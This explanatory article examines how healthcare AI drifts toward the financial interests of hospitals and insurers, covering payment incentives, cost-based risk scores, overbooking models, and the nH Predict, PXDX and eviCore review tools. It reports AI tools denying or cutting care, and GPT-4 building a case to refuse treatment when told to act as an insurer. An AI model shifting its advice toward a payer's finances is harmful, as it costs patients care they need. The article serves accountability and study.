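# Healthcare AI that serves institutions at patients' expense, and why it is harder to define and detect than fatal failure

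## How healthcare is paid for and where AI enters

Hospitals, insurers and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict what patients will cost, draft clinical notes, propose billing codes, review requests for coverage and advise on treatment. These systems can develop institution-serving bias, a systematic shift in their outputs towards the financial interest of the organisation that built, bought or sponsors them, at patients' expense. This bias is a form of misalignment, meaning a gap between what a system's behaviour promotes and what it ought to promote. The usual standard for what it ought to promote is the patient's interest, although some people dispute this. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

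*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. One AI system, shaped by a hospital that earns a fee for each service, recommends magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to rule out rare but serious conditions, and the scan also brings the hospital income. Another system, tuned by an insurer, recommends waiting and suggests physical therapy. Guidelines recommend delaying an MRI until four weeks after the pain begins, because most patients improve by themselves in that time, as a speaker noted at a 2016 radiologists' meeting on when to order scans (*Summary of the proceedings of the international forum 2016*). But a doctor who suspects a tumour or an infection has good reason not to wait. Both recommendations therefore fall inside the defensible range, the set of options that a competent clinician could justify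 for a given patient. The man cannot tell from the advice that he would have heard something else if a different organisation had paid for the software.

A mortality-type failure is different because it is defined by a death or another severe, countable injury. If a system misses an infection and the patient dies, the hospital can review the chart and the date of death, and over many patients it can compare the death rate with the expected one. The back-pain case has no such event. The man may pay for a scan and worry over a harmless finding, or he may wait and spend a few weeks in pain. Either could have happened with a doctor who had no financial stake. The shift would be visible only in the proportions across thousands of patients, and a search for excess deaths would miss it. Laboratory tests have a similar gap. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Share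 Your Doctor's Priorities?* that the leading benchmarks for medical language models (AI systems that read and write text) concentrate on accurate reasoning and avoiding harm. A model can do well on both and still favour one reasonable option over another.

### Which way each payment method pushes

Fee-for-service pays a provider for each service delivered, such as a visit, a scan or an operation. Capitation pays a fixed amount per person for a period, whatever care that person needs. Suppose one more MRI costs *c* to perform and has a fee of *p*. Whether or not the patient needs it, the scan changes the provider's balance by *p − c* under fee-for-service, which is a gain whenever the fee exceeds the cost, and by *−c* under capitation, which pays no additional fee.

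Economists worked out how payment methods affect care long before anyone applied machine learning to it. In a model by Ellis and McGuire, summarised in *Custom-made health-care*, fee-for-service leads to too many services and capitation to too few, and many empirical studies have found that doctors respond this way. *Efficiency of Ontario primary care physicians across payment models* describes how fee-for-service in Canada also gives doctors a reason to hold more and shorter visits, sometimes with a rule of one problem per visit, while capitation gives them a reason to enrol more patients.

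For inpatients, many US hospitals work under a mixture of the two. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays about 3,150 acute-care hospitals a fixed amount per admission. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, explains the calculation in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025). The base payment for fiscal year 2026 is $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital. Medicare adjusts both amounts for local wages and multiplies them by a weight for the patient's diagnosis group, one of 772. Leaving aside other adjustments, the hospital receives $7,277 for a patient in a group with a weight of 1.0 and about $10,900 for one in a group with a weight of 1.5. An extra day in hospital usually doesn't increase the payment.

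A hospital paid this way earns more by shortening stays. *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), from the Arkansas health-policy centre ACHI, lists financial pressure to discharge patients quickly among the payment method's effects. The hospital can also earn more by recording more, because most diagnosis groups are split into two or three payment levels depending on whether the chart shows a complication or a second illness. Medicare partly offsets the incentive to shorten stays by cutting the payment when a hospital transfers certain patients early and by paying extra for unusually costly stays.

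Medicare Advantage brings capitation to the same population. Private insurers run it, and the government pays them a fixed sum per member, adjusted for the member's recorded diagnoses. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 55 percent of eligible people had joined by 2025, and the payment averages $16,242 per member in 2026. MedPAC describes the fixed payment favourably, as an incentive to cut unnecessary services and do more prevention, but insurers also keep what they save by cutting necessary services. The *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary* (2026) puts the plans' spending on medical services 15 to 18 percent below what fee-for-service Medicare would have spent, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the difference was waste.

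The adjustment for diagnoses also gives plans an incentive to raise coding intensity, which is the number and severity of the diagnoses or services billed. MedPAC projects that members' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent higher than those of similar people in fee-for-service Medicare, and about 4 percent higher after the government's standard correction. Some of the difference comes from fuller record-keeping and some from upcoding, which is billing for more than the facts support. MedPAC says the causes often can't be separated with the available data. It estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on these members than it would have under fee-for-service. Coding accounts for $22 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from plans attracting people who cost less than their scores predict. According to *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* in Becker's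 Payer Issues, insurers reject the estimate, and the leaders of the agency that runs Medicare have published different figures on coding.

An insurer that receives a fixed sum also needs a way to limit services. One way is prior authorization, a review before the patient gets a service to decide whether the insurer will cover it. The reviewer applies the standard of medical necessity, which care must meet for the insurer to pay and which is set by a law, contract or guideline. Insurers say they use these reviews to prevent low-value care as well as to restrain costs. Whatever the motive, the reviews push towards less care or later care. *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care*, from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, counts nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024. Traditional Medicare has rarely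 used the practice, though a pilot programme brought it to some states in 2026.

Healthcare organisations, including public and non-profit ones, also seek cost recovery, which means covering the cost of care, or of a system, from fees, billing or savings. The purest form is a payment method in which Medicare reimburses about 1,350 small rural hospitals for their reasonable costs, leaving them little reason either to skimp on care or to economise. Other hospitals are under daily pressure to cover their costs. Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal *NEJM AI*, described this pressure at academic hospitals in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). Their margins are thin, the large non-profit system Mass General Brigham runs at a loss, and hospitals in that position might turn to AI that improves billing or expands their best-paid specialties.

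### One patient, from consultation to bill

If the man with back pain were now 67 and in a Medicare Advantage plan, software might have given him a risk score before he saw anyone. The plan or a clinic uses these scores to choose patients for extra help. The scores often predict cost, which is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what matters, in this case how much care he needs.

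During the visit, an ambient scribe records the patient's symptoms, using software that listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note. A treatment-advice tool may suggest the MRI or waiting. If the doctor orders the scan, a request goes to the health plan, where another system may check it against the coverage rules. After the visit, coding software reads the note and suggests codes for the diagnoses and services. If the patient later needs surgery and then post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay), an algorithm may estimate how many days of that care the plan should cover.

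A fee-for-service clinic earns more if the patient has the scan, while a capitated plan spends less if he doesn't, so each can act as a check on the other. But both may benefit from a longer list of diagnoses, which may support a higher fee for the clinic and a higher payment for the plan. A tool that finds more diagnoses may therefore meet less resistance than one that finds more reasons to scan.

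AI models then learn from claims, the records that clinics and hospitals submit for payment. Claims contain the minimum that payment requires, and the US National Academies have warned that in many instances they do not accurately reflect the services a patient received. These models therefore learn what providers billed, and a patient's next risk score may depend on those billing records.

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that vendors price these tools. Under usage-based pricing, a customer pays for each user or each test. A scribe licence, for example, brings a hospital no new revenue by itself, so managers may justify it by lower staff turnover, extra appointments or notes that support better billing. Under performance-based pricing, the vendor takes a share of the result, such as a percentage of the extra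 revenue from a coding tool or of the savings from managing post-acute care. Performance-based pricing deserves more suspicion because the vendor earns more the further the output moves in the customer's favour. Jain and colleagues warn of upcoding with coding tools and denial of care with tools that manage post-acute care.

### Early warnings

In *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* (2018), Char, Shah and Magnus warned that designers of clinical systems could face temptations like Volkswagen's, whose software lowered a car's emissions only during tests. A designer might teach a system to steer doctors towards actions that improve a hospital's quality scores without improving care. A system might also raise profits for its designer or purchaser, without doctors' knowledge, by recommending drugs, tests or devices in which they hold a stake or by changing where doctors refer patients.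 Magnus told The Stanford Daily that this kind of intentional bias worried him most, and that staff felt pressure over costs "even in a not-for-profit hospital".

A year later, *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) described a more mundane and perhaps more likely way for AI to serve institutions at patients' expense. Sparrow and Hatherley doubted that clinicians would spend the time AI saves on longer conversations with patients. Institutions can count patients treated far more easily than they can measure care, so they may use the time to see more patients.

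Kenneth Mandl of Boston Children's Hospital uses the word "biomarkup" to describe how commercial interests influence the creation, adoption and interpretation of seemingly objective medical measures (interviewed in Palmer, 2025). The idea came to him when he saw that drawing attention to a test for patients who needed a helpful drug was also a way to sell more of the drug. In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, he extended the idea to AI tools that raise reimbursement by nudging clinicians towards more lucrative care. This can happen even when the designer is honest and the measure is accurate, because a company need only influence what the tool measures or where the line falls between normal and abnormal.

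These were predictions, not measurements of harm to patients. Some later evidence concerns marketing. *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* found makers of dental AI promoting features that persuade patients to accept treatment, partly as a way to increase revenue.

### What AI changes

The incentives are older than AI. In Norway, the general practitioners who refer most often for potentially low-value MRI scans, including scans of the lower back, do so at three times the rate of those who refer least, according to *Variations in general practitioners' referrals to low-value MRI examinations in Norway*. Practitioners with higher hourly fee income made more of these referrals, though a comparison of registry data cannot prove that the fees caused them. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories* describes how pop-up alerts in ordinary electronic records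 software can also reflect the interests of hospitals, drug companies or doctors without the recipient knowing.

Variation like Norway's is wasteful, but it gives patients some protection, since a second doctor may well decide differently. A widely used model could remove that protection. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 physicians and 12 language models the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable answers. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 percent of the physicians chose the same answer. Each model answered every case ten times, and 11 of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models were no less consistent on cases where the physicians were more divided. The dilemmas tested ethical priorities and did not involve revenue, and most of the models fell within the physicians' range. But even an ordinary preference in one model could affect every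 patient whose hospital or insurer relied on it.

Small preferences in an AI system can move large sums when they affect many decisions. Kohane estimates that a three percent fall in approvals across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars. A shift of three percentage points across the 53 million Medicare Advantage decisions of 2024 would change about 1.6 million of them. For comparison, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024* (2026). Human reviewers' time limits how many cheap services an insurer will question. Once software is in place, each additional review costs very little, so it becomes worthwhile to check requests that insurers would previously have let through.

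The source of the pressure is also harder to see in an AI system. A patient can find out that a doctor owns the scanner, but an AI system's preference may lie in its training data, a threshold or a line of instructions that neither doctor nor patient reads. In Harvard Magazine, Kohane gives the example of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended treatment when instructed to assess the case as a paediatric hormone specialist, but produced a scientifically grounded case for refusing to pay when instructed to take the position of an insurance representative.

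## Predicting cost instead of need

If a developer trains a model to predict what an institution pays, the model can serve the institution's interests without anyone instructing it to.

Suppose a clinic or insurer wants to offer extra help to its sickest patients. It would like to rank them by need, but no database has a column for need. Insurance claims do have a column for cost, and sicker patients cost more on average, so developers often train the model to predict cost. The quantity that a model learns to predict is its label, and in this case the label is a proxy target. A simplified formula shows what goes wrong:

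*recorded cost = need × access + noise*

Need is the value of the care a patient should receive in a year. Access is the share of that care the patient gets, and noise is chance variation in the bills.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel will each need $10,000 of care next year. Ruth lives near the hospital, has paid sick leave and gets 90 percent of the care she needs, so she will cost $9,000. Daniel works shifts, has no car and gets 60 percent, so he will cost $6,000. If a model predicts both costs perfectly and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only Ruth gets in. A patient with Ruth's access qualifies by needing about $8,900 of care, while a patient with Daniel's access has to need about $13,300, or 50 percent more.

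Predicting cost more accurately makes this worse. A crude model that couldn't tell the two apart might predict $7,500 for each. It would be wrong by $1,500 both times, but it would correctly rank them equally. With data on postcodes or past use of care, the model's error falls because it learns that Daniel will probably go without care, so it ranks him lower.

The $4,000 of care that Daniel needs and doesn't get costs the payer nothing that year, so the label doesn't include it. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) observes that treatment people can't reach is by definition cheaper. The score therefore ranks patients by what they will cost the payer, even if everyone involved believes it ranks them by need. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) calls the general problem label bias, in which the label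 means different things for different patients because unequal care has affected it.

### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a commercial product used across the United States. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the country each year.

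The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured under risk-based contracts, which generally make a hospital bear part of the loss when patients cost more than expected. The main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. Each year the algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for that year from the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

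At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. These results matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

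The cost predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less surgery in hospital and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to difficulties with transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

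The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the size of the gap, not the effect of using a new label.

To test the effect of the label directly, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows what share of each total came from the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and what share of those patients were Black. "Avoidable spending" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

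| What the model predicts | Share of total spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total spending to chronic illnesses nearly doubled the Black share of the group. A competent developer could defend any of the three labels.

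Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

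After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, Optum, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and Optum then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They continued to work together on a better label, with the researchers unpaid. An Optum spokesperson nevertheless told the magazine Undark that the study "grossly mischaracterized" a cost-prediction algorithm.

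These figures describe one product as it worked in the mid-2010s. The study compared patients by race, and it didn't calculate what the hospital gained or follow the patients left out of the programme to see whether their health suffered. It provides strong evidence that using cost as a label can rank sicker people lower, but much weaker evidence about anyone's motive. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the bias could arise inadvertently from reasonable choices.

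### Is cost a fair target for a programme meant to save money?

Optum's description of its product suggests the defence that the model was built to predict cost and did so. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme was partly meant to reduce spending. It was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

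But the programme can't necessarily save much money on an expensive patient. A planned course of chemotherapy may be very expensive, for example, and a care-management nurse can do little to reduce the bill. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes reduce costs mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

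If the aim is to save money, then, avoidable spending is a better target than total spending. In the table, the highest-risk group from the model trained on avoidable spending accounted for 21.5 percent of all avoidable spending, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total spending and 18.2 percent for the model trained on illness. These figures do not measure how much spending the programme would have prevented, but they suggest that a hospital interested only in savings would have lost very little by ranking patients on illness instead of total spending.

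The total-spending label was clearly better at finding expensive patients, which is useful for setting a budget. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) draws this distinction for actuaries, arguing that spending forecasts can inform prices and reserves, but that spending alone may be the wrong basis for deciding who would benefit from more care. The defence therefore works when a forecast is used only for financial planning, but is much weaker when the same forecast is used to decide which patients get a nurse.

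A count of illnesses is also only a proxy for need. People who have trouble seeing a doctor also have fewer diagnoses on record, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis as a source of error in medical labels. In Medicare Advantage, a label built from recorded diagnoses could also reflect how intensively the plans code diagnoses. Ideally the model would predict how much each patient would gain from the programme. That requires estimating what would happen to the same person with and without it, and health systems usually avoid making this estimate by assuming that the neediest patients gain most.

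Some later work is designed to distinguish illness from cost. UC Davis Health (2025) describes BE-FAIR, a model its team built to identify people who may benefit from care management before their problems lead to an emergency visit or hospital stay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a statistical paper, treats next year's illnesses and next year's costs as separate outcomes. In its healthcare example, an algorithm makes an error when it enrols a healthy person or leaves out a very sick one, regardless of what their care costs.

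### Why accuracy checks miss the problem

A developer normally tests a model on patients whose records were kept out of the training data. Those records contain the same cost column, so the test, like the training, measures how well the model predicts cost. In the example of Ruth and Daniel, the model would get a perfect result.

Checking for racial bias doesn't help if the check uses the same column. One common test is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever group they belong to. For a score *R*, an outcome *Y* and the groups *B* and *W*, it requires

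*E*[*Y* | *R*, *B*] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, *W*]

where *E* means the average. With cost as *Y*, the commercial algorithm came close to passing at every level of risk. With chronic illnesses as *Y*, it failed by a whole illness at the cut-off for the programme. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, which grew out of a congressional inquiry to a US health research agency, uses the second standard: an unbiased algorithm is one for which patients with the same score have the same basic needs.

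More elaborate fairness measures have the same limitation. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) warn that measures calculated from the observed data can't detect or correct a badly chosen prediction problem or an error in measuring the outcome. Rajkomar and colleagues give an example from emergency care. If hospitals used to send too few African American women with chest pain for an urgent heart procedure, a model that repeats those decisions will look correct.

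To find the problem, a tester needs a measure of patients' need that isn't derived from the training label. *RISED* (2026), a proposed set of checks for use before a hospital adopts a model, requires such a measure, and its software warns users who supply the label itself instead. Obermeyer and colleagues had one because they could link the algorithm's scores to medical records and blood tests. They also knew exactly what the algorithm predicted, which outside researchers rarely know about a commercial product.

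The researchers also had a suitable comparison, because earlier studies had shown that Black patients received less care than White patients for the same needs. But the formula doesn't include race. A White patient with no car and no sick leave would also get too low a score, and comparing racial averages wouldn't reveal it.

### Discharge help and overbooked appointments

Hospitals can produce a similar result without predicting cost. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that predicts which inpatients could go home earliest and sends its few case managers, who arrange discharges, to those patients first to prevent delays. A hospital that receives a fixed payment per admission has a financial reason to do this. If living in a poor or mainly African American neighbourhood predicts a longer stay, more of the case managers' help goes to patients from richer, mainly white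 neighbourhoods.

Unlike the cost example, this thought experiment separates the quality of the data and the forecast from how the hospital uses them. The hospital records the length of each stay correctly, and the forecast may be good, but the hospital's use of it causes the problem. The same forecast could send case managers first to the patients with the longest expected stays, who may have the most days to save. (Insurers also use such forecasts to decide when to stop paying for post-acute care.) Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead aim for equal allocation, giving each group a proportionate share of the help, possibly after adjusting for differences in illness.

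Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so some overbook and use a model to decide which patients should share a slot. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains the method with five patients and four half-hour slots. The software puts the two patients least likely to attend into the same slot, and a third who is also unlikely to attend into the next one. If the first two both arrive, one of them waits 30 minutes and the third is delayed too. The patient with the first appointment of the morning never waits. The software chooses this schedule because it minimises a weighted sum of the patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

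In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) applied leading scheduling methods to data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients missed more appointments. The schedules made Black patients wait about 30 percent longer than other patients. The predictions were accurate on average, but a patient who came on time still waited longer because others had missed appointments. Shanklin and colleagues add that patients who have a bad experience may find it harder or less appealing to come back, which would make the next prediction of a missed visit more likely to come true.

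Overbooking based on no-show predictions does benefit patients as a whole. *Decision analysis framework for predicting no-shows to appointments using machine learning algorithms* cites a comparison in which using predictions cut staff overtime by 27 percent, total costs by 3 percent and waiting times by at least 6 percent compared with overbooking without them. But the average wait can fall while the same patients repeatedly face the waits that remain.

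The clinic in Samorani's study could have removed the racial gap at very little cost. Shanklin and colleagues report four attempts:

- Dropping the predictions altogether removed the gap but made the schedule 14 percent less efficient.
- Removing information such as postcode and employment left a 10 percent gap, because a patient's past missed visits also correlate with race, and lost 4 percent of efficiency.
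- Keeping the predictions but minimising the wait of whichever individual patients expected the longest one left an 8 percent gap and also lost 4 percent.
- Keeping the predictions and minimising the wait of the racial group that expected to wait longest left no significant gap and lost only 1 percent.

The last of these left the predictive model alone and changed the goal of the scheduling. But it requires the clinic to use race openly, which some practitioners may be reluctant to do.

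Clinics are still interested in overbooking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes a system that double-books likely absentees to "minimize costs to the clinic", and *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (2026) proposes overbooking alongside reminders and help with transport. The predictions aren't always good enough for this. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (2025) found that one model overestimated the risk for high-risk patients, the ones a clinic would double-book. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found that missed imaging visits and long waits at a Toronto children's hospital both varied with family income and the number of caregivers, but it doesn't show that overbooking caused the waits.

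A clinic can also respond to a predicted absence by phoning the patient. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, reviews the evidence and finds it much stronger for calls than for overbooking. In three trials, calls to patients at high risk of missing a visit cut missed appointments by a median of 39 percent, while three studies of overbooking left its effect very uncertain. In a randomised study at a US health system serving mostly disadvantaged patients, calls reduced the share of visits missed by Black patients from 42 to 36 percent, a larger fall than among patients overall. Another US health system tried using its software vendor's model for outreach and rejected overbooking as unfair. Missed visits at its 12 clinics fell by an average of 9 percent, although the only comparison was with the year before.

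## Insurers' tools for limiting covered care

Insurers use forecasts of how long a patient will need care to decide when to stop paying for it. The best-known tool is nH Predict, developed by naviHealth, a company that Medicare Advantage insurers hire to manage post-acute care. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020.

In March 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported on an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin who went to a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict compared her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients, and estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes described severe pain and she could not dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for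 over three weeks of further care.

Even an accurate forecast of a patient's stay can be a poor limit on coverage. If the software predicts the median stay of similar patients, a limit set at that length would have been too short for half of them. If some of the earlier stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, the forecast itself will be too short, just as cost data leave out care that patients never received.

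### From forecast to notice

The forecast affects patients through the staff who manage their cases. In November 2023 STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that UnitedHealth had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the forecast and later tightened the target to 1 percent, or about four hours on a 17-day stay.

When the insurer decides to stop paying, the patient receives a written notice, normally at least two days before coverage ends. She can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, but she must ask by noon on the day before coverage ends. If she stays and loses the appeal, she may have to pay for the extra days. If she goes home, the insurer saves money whether or not she was ready to leave. Unless she appeals, nobody outside the company is likely to review the decision.

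The families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that nH Predict overrode doctors' decisions, ended medically necessary care too early and left families to pay, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. Their complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's forecasts, and that it kept using the tool because only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. A federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case has not reached a verdict, but in September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's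 request to narrow the first stage of discovery, which may reveal more about how staff used the forecasts.

Optum denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It told Becker's that staff use the tool as a guide to inform families and providers about the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. It said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

Optum's description and STAT's reporting could both be true. A human may make every decision, but if managers judge that person by how closely stays match the forecast, the forecast will influence the decisions. The reported target is good evidence of pressure on staff, but it doesn't show how many stays ended early as a result. Measuring that would require comparing patients' condition at discharge with and without the target.

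### Denials of post-acute care

The best public figures cover a different decision, whether a patient may enter a post-acute facility at all. *Refusal of Recovery*, published in October 2024 by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. In 2022 UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied these requests at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

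UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews during those years, partly through naviHealth, so automation is a plausible cause of the increase. But many insurers had relaxed their reviews in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so some increase was likely anyway. A company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the subcommittee's staff had mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care.

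Later federal figures allow a comparison between companies. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests from June 2024 at 19 insurers, which cover 29.3 million people, or about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in post-acute and long-term care. The table combines the inspector general's results, as reported by KFF, with the average amount traditional Medicare paid per stay in 2023. The last row, for all services in 2024, comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

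| Type of care | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| All services | | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

Insurers denied the most expensive kinds of stay most often. A financial motive would produce this pattern, but so might honest review if many of those patients could recover as well in a cheaper facility. The differences between insurers are harder to explain by medicine alone. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports denial rates for skilled nursing facilities ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent. For long-term care and rehabilitation hospitals, for-profit contracts had higher denial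 rates than non-profit ones, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

NaviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that did their own reviews denied 11 percent, and other contractors 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that members appealed. These figures raise serious doubts about naviHealth's reviews of admissions, but they provide little evidence about nH Predict's forecasts of how long a patient should stay after admission.

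The insurers' trade association, AHIP, replied that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of post-acute care, as well as denials caused by missing documents. But patients still wait for care when a missing document is the reason. KFF reports that a denied request delayed care by five to six days on average. Many members pay a daily charge for their hospital bed while they wait.

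An older study better estimates how many denials are wrong, because it sampled denials at random instead of relying on patients who appealed. In 2022 the inspector general's office had experts examine 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It concluded that 13 percent were errors, according to APTA (2022), the US physical therapists' association. The insurers' reviewers had applied criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, asked for unnecessary documents or made mistakes, some of them in computerised steps. If the same share applied to the 4.1 million denials of 2024, about 530,000 would have been wrong, though most would have followed the rules.

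### How rarely patients appeal

Out of every 1,000 requests for a skilled nursing facility, insurers deny about 120. Patients or their doctors appeal about 22 of those denials and win about 20. Nobody appeals the other 98. Across all services, roughly 3.6 million denials from 2024 went unappealed.

Nobody knows how many of those denials would have been overturned on appeal, since patients may appeal the strongest cases and insurers may give way for reasons other than the merits. But an insurer can predict that most people won't appeal. Someone who has just left hospital has to gather records and meet a short deadline while ill, or find a relative to do it. People with household incomes below $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial, according to research cited in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a test of AI agents that help patients obtain care. The savings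 from wrong denials may therefore come disproportionately from poorer patients, even if the software treats every request alike.

### Cigna's bulk reviews and eviCore's threshold

In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the insurer Cigna called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one that Cigna accepted for that test or procedure. If it wasn't, the software put the bill in a batch for a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said he could sign off on 50 denials in about ten seconds. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal.

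Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple sorting tool that used no AI, sped up payment to doctors, and couldn't deny anyone care because the reviews happened after treatment. The timing matters because getting a surprise bill is different from never getting the test. But even simple matching rules made it worthwhile for Cigna to question low-cost tests. The case also shows that a human signature may add little when software has already sorted the claims for rejection.

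EviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews prior authorization requests for Cigna and many other insurers. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in October 2024 that its software scores each request by how likely it is to be approved. The software automatically approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. EviCore can move the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial".

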